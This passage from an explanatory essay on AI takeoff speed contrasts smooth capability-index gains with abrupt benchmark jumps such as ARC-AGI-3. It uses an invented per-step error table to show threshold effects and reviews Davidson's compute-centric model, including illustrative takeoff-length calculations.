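If experiments do turn out to be a hard limit on takeoff speed, that speed will depend on the compute available for them, which has been growing mainly because of spending. Price-performance would determine how fast that compute grows only if budgets stopped rising.

### Smooth scores and sudden ones

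Whether AI has progressed smoothly depends on the measure. Epoch AI finds that the best score on its Capabilities Index has risen by about 14 to 15 points a year since 2024. Scores on a single test can rise much more abruptly. ARC-AGI-3, for example, is a set of interactive puzzles that people can solve without instructions. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, reports that the best frontier model scored 0.5 percent when the test appeared in March 2026. In early September, the best score the foundation reported on its standard harness, the software through which a model takes the test, was 62.7 percent.

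At its usual pace, the index rises only about seven points in six months. Both measures can still be right, because many tasks require a long series of correct steps. In the invented example below, an AI system's error rate per step halves every year, and a single error ruins the task.

| Year | Errors per step | 10-step tasks completed | 100-step tasks completed | 1,000-step tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
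| 0 | 8% | 43% | 0.02% | 0% |
| 1 | 4% | 66% | 2% | 0% |
| 2 | 2% | 82% | 13% | 0% |
| 3 | 1% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 4 | 0.5% | 95% | 61% | 0.7% |
| 5 | 0.25% | 98% | 78% | 8% |

The error rate falls along a straight line on a logarithmic chart, but success on 100-step tasks barely improves in the first year and then rises from 2 to 61 percent in three years. An index that combines short and long tasks would rise more evenly, partly because averaging includes some tasks that are improving at their fastest rate at any given time. Developers may also have prepared for ARC-AGI-3 once it was public, which would make scores on that test rise faster than general ability.

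Practical uses have thresholds too. A company may have to check all of an agent's work until the agent is reliable enough to leave alone, and then it can suddenly save most of the cost of checking. These thresholds weaken Christiano's argument that people will find profitable uses for weaker systems first, but they don't refute it, because different companies can tolerate different error rates.

Large gains in ability can also have little effect. Yudkowsky gives the example of vaccines, where cutting design time from a day to an hour hardly matters if testing and approval take months. He expects economic output to stay close to its old trend until AI can get around such delays, and then to change suddenly. On his view, smooth economic growth would be no more reassuring than smooth chip prices.

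### How long a takeoff could last

Davidson's 2023 compute-centric model combines growth in hardware, spending and algorithms. It measures takeoff from when AI could readily do 20 percent of the economy's cognitive tasks to when it could do all of them. Assuming that AI reaches that level by 2100, he gave a 10 percent chance that takeoff would last less than three months, 25 percent less than a year, 50 percent less than three years, and 80 percent less than ten years. These times are short partly because he expected AI to automate much of AI research before the rest of the economy.

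None of this requires a jump in any input. The next table shows how long it would take at different growth rates if, for illustration, effective compute grows 10,000-fold during takeoff.

| What drives the growth | Growth in effective compute per year | Length of takeoff |
|---|---|---|
| Price-performance alone, at 37% a year | 1.37-fold | 29 years |
| Training compute at its recent pace | 5-fold | 5.7 years |
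| Training compute, with algorithmic efficiency tripling | 15-fold | 3.4 years |
| The same, at three times the logarithmic growth rate | about 3,400-fold | 1.1 years |

In a 2025 METR study that Cunningham and colleagues cite, experts gave a median 20 percent chance that effective compute would grow three times as fast by 2029, and skilled general forecasters gave 8 percent.

Growth is perfectly smooth in every row, yet takeoff lasts from one year to three decades. The hardware record makes it unlikely that a sudden fall in the cost of computation will cause an abrupt takeoff. It would also be good evidence for a slow takeoff if budgets stopped growing and each improvement in algorithms needed more compute. But it puts no firm limit on how quickly developers can increase their spending, make better use of their existing chips, or automate their own research.
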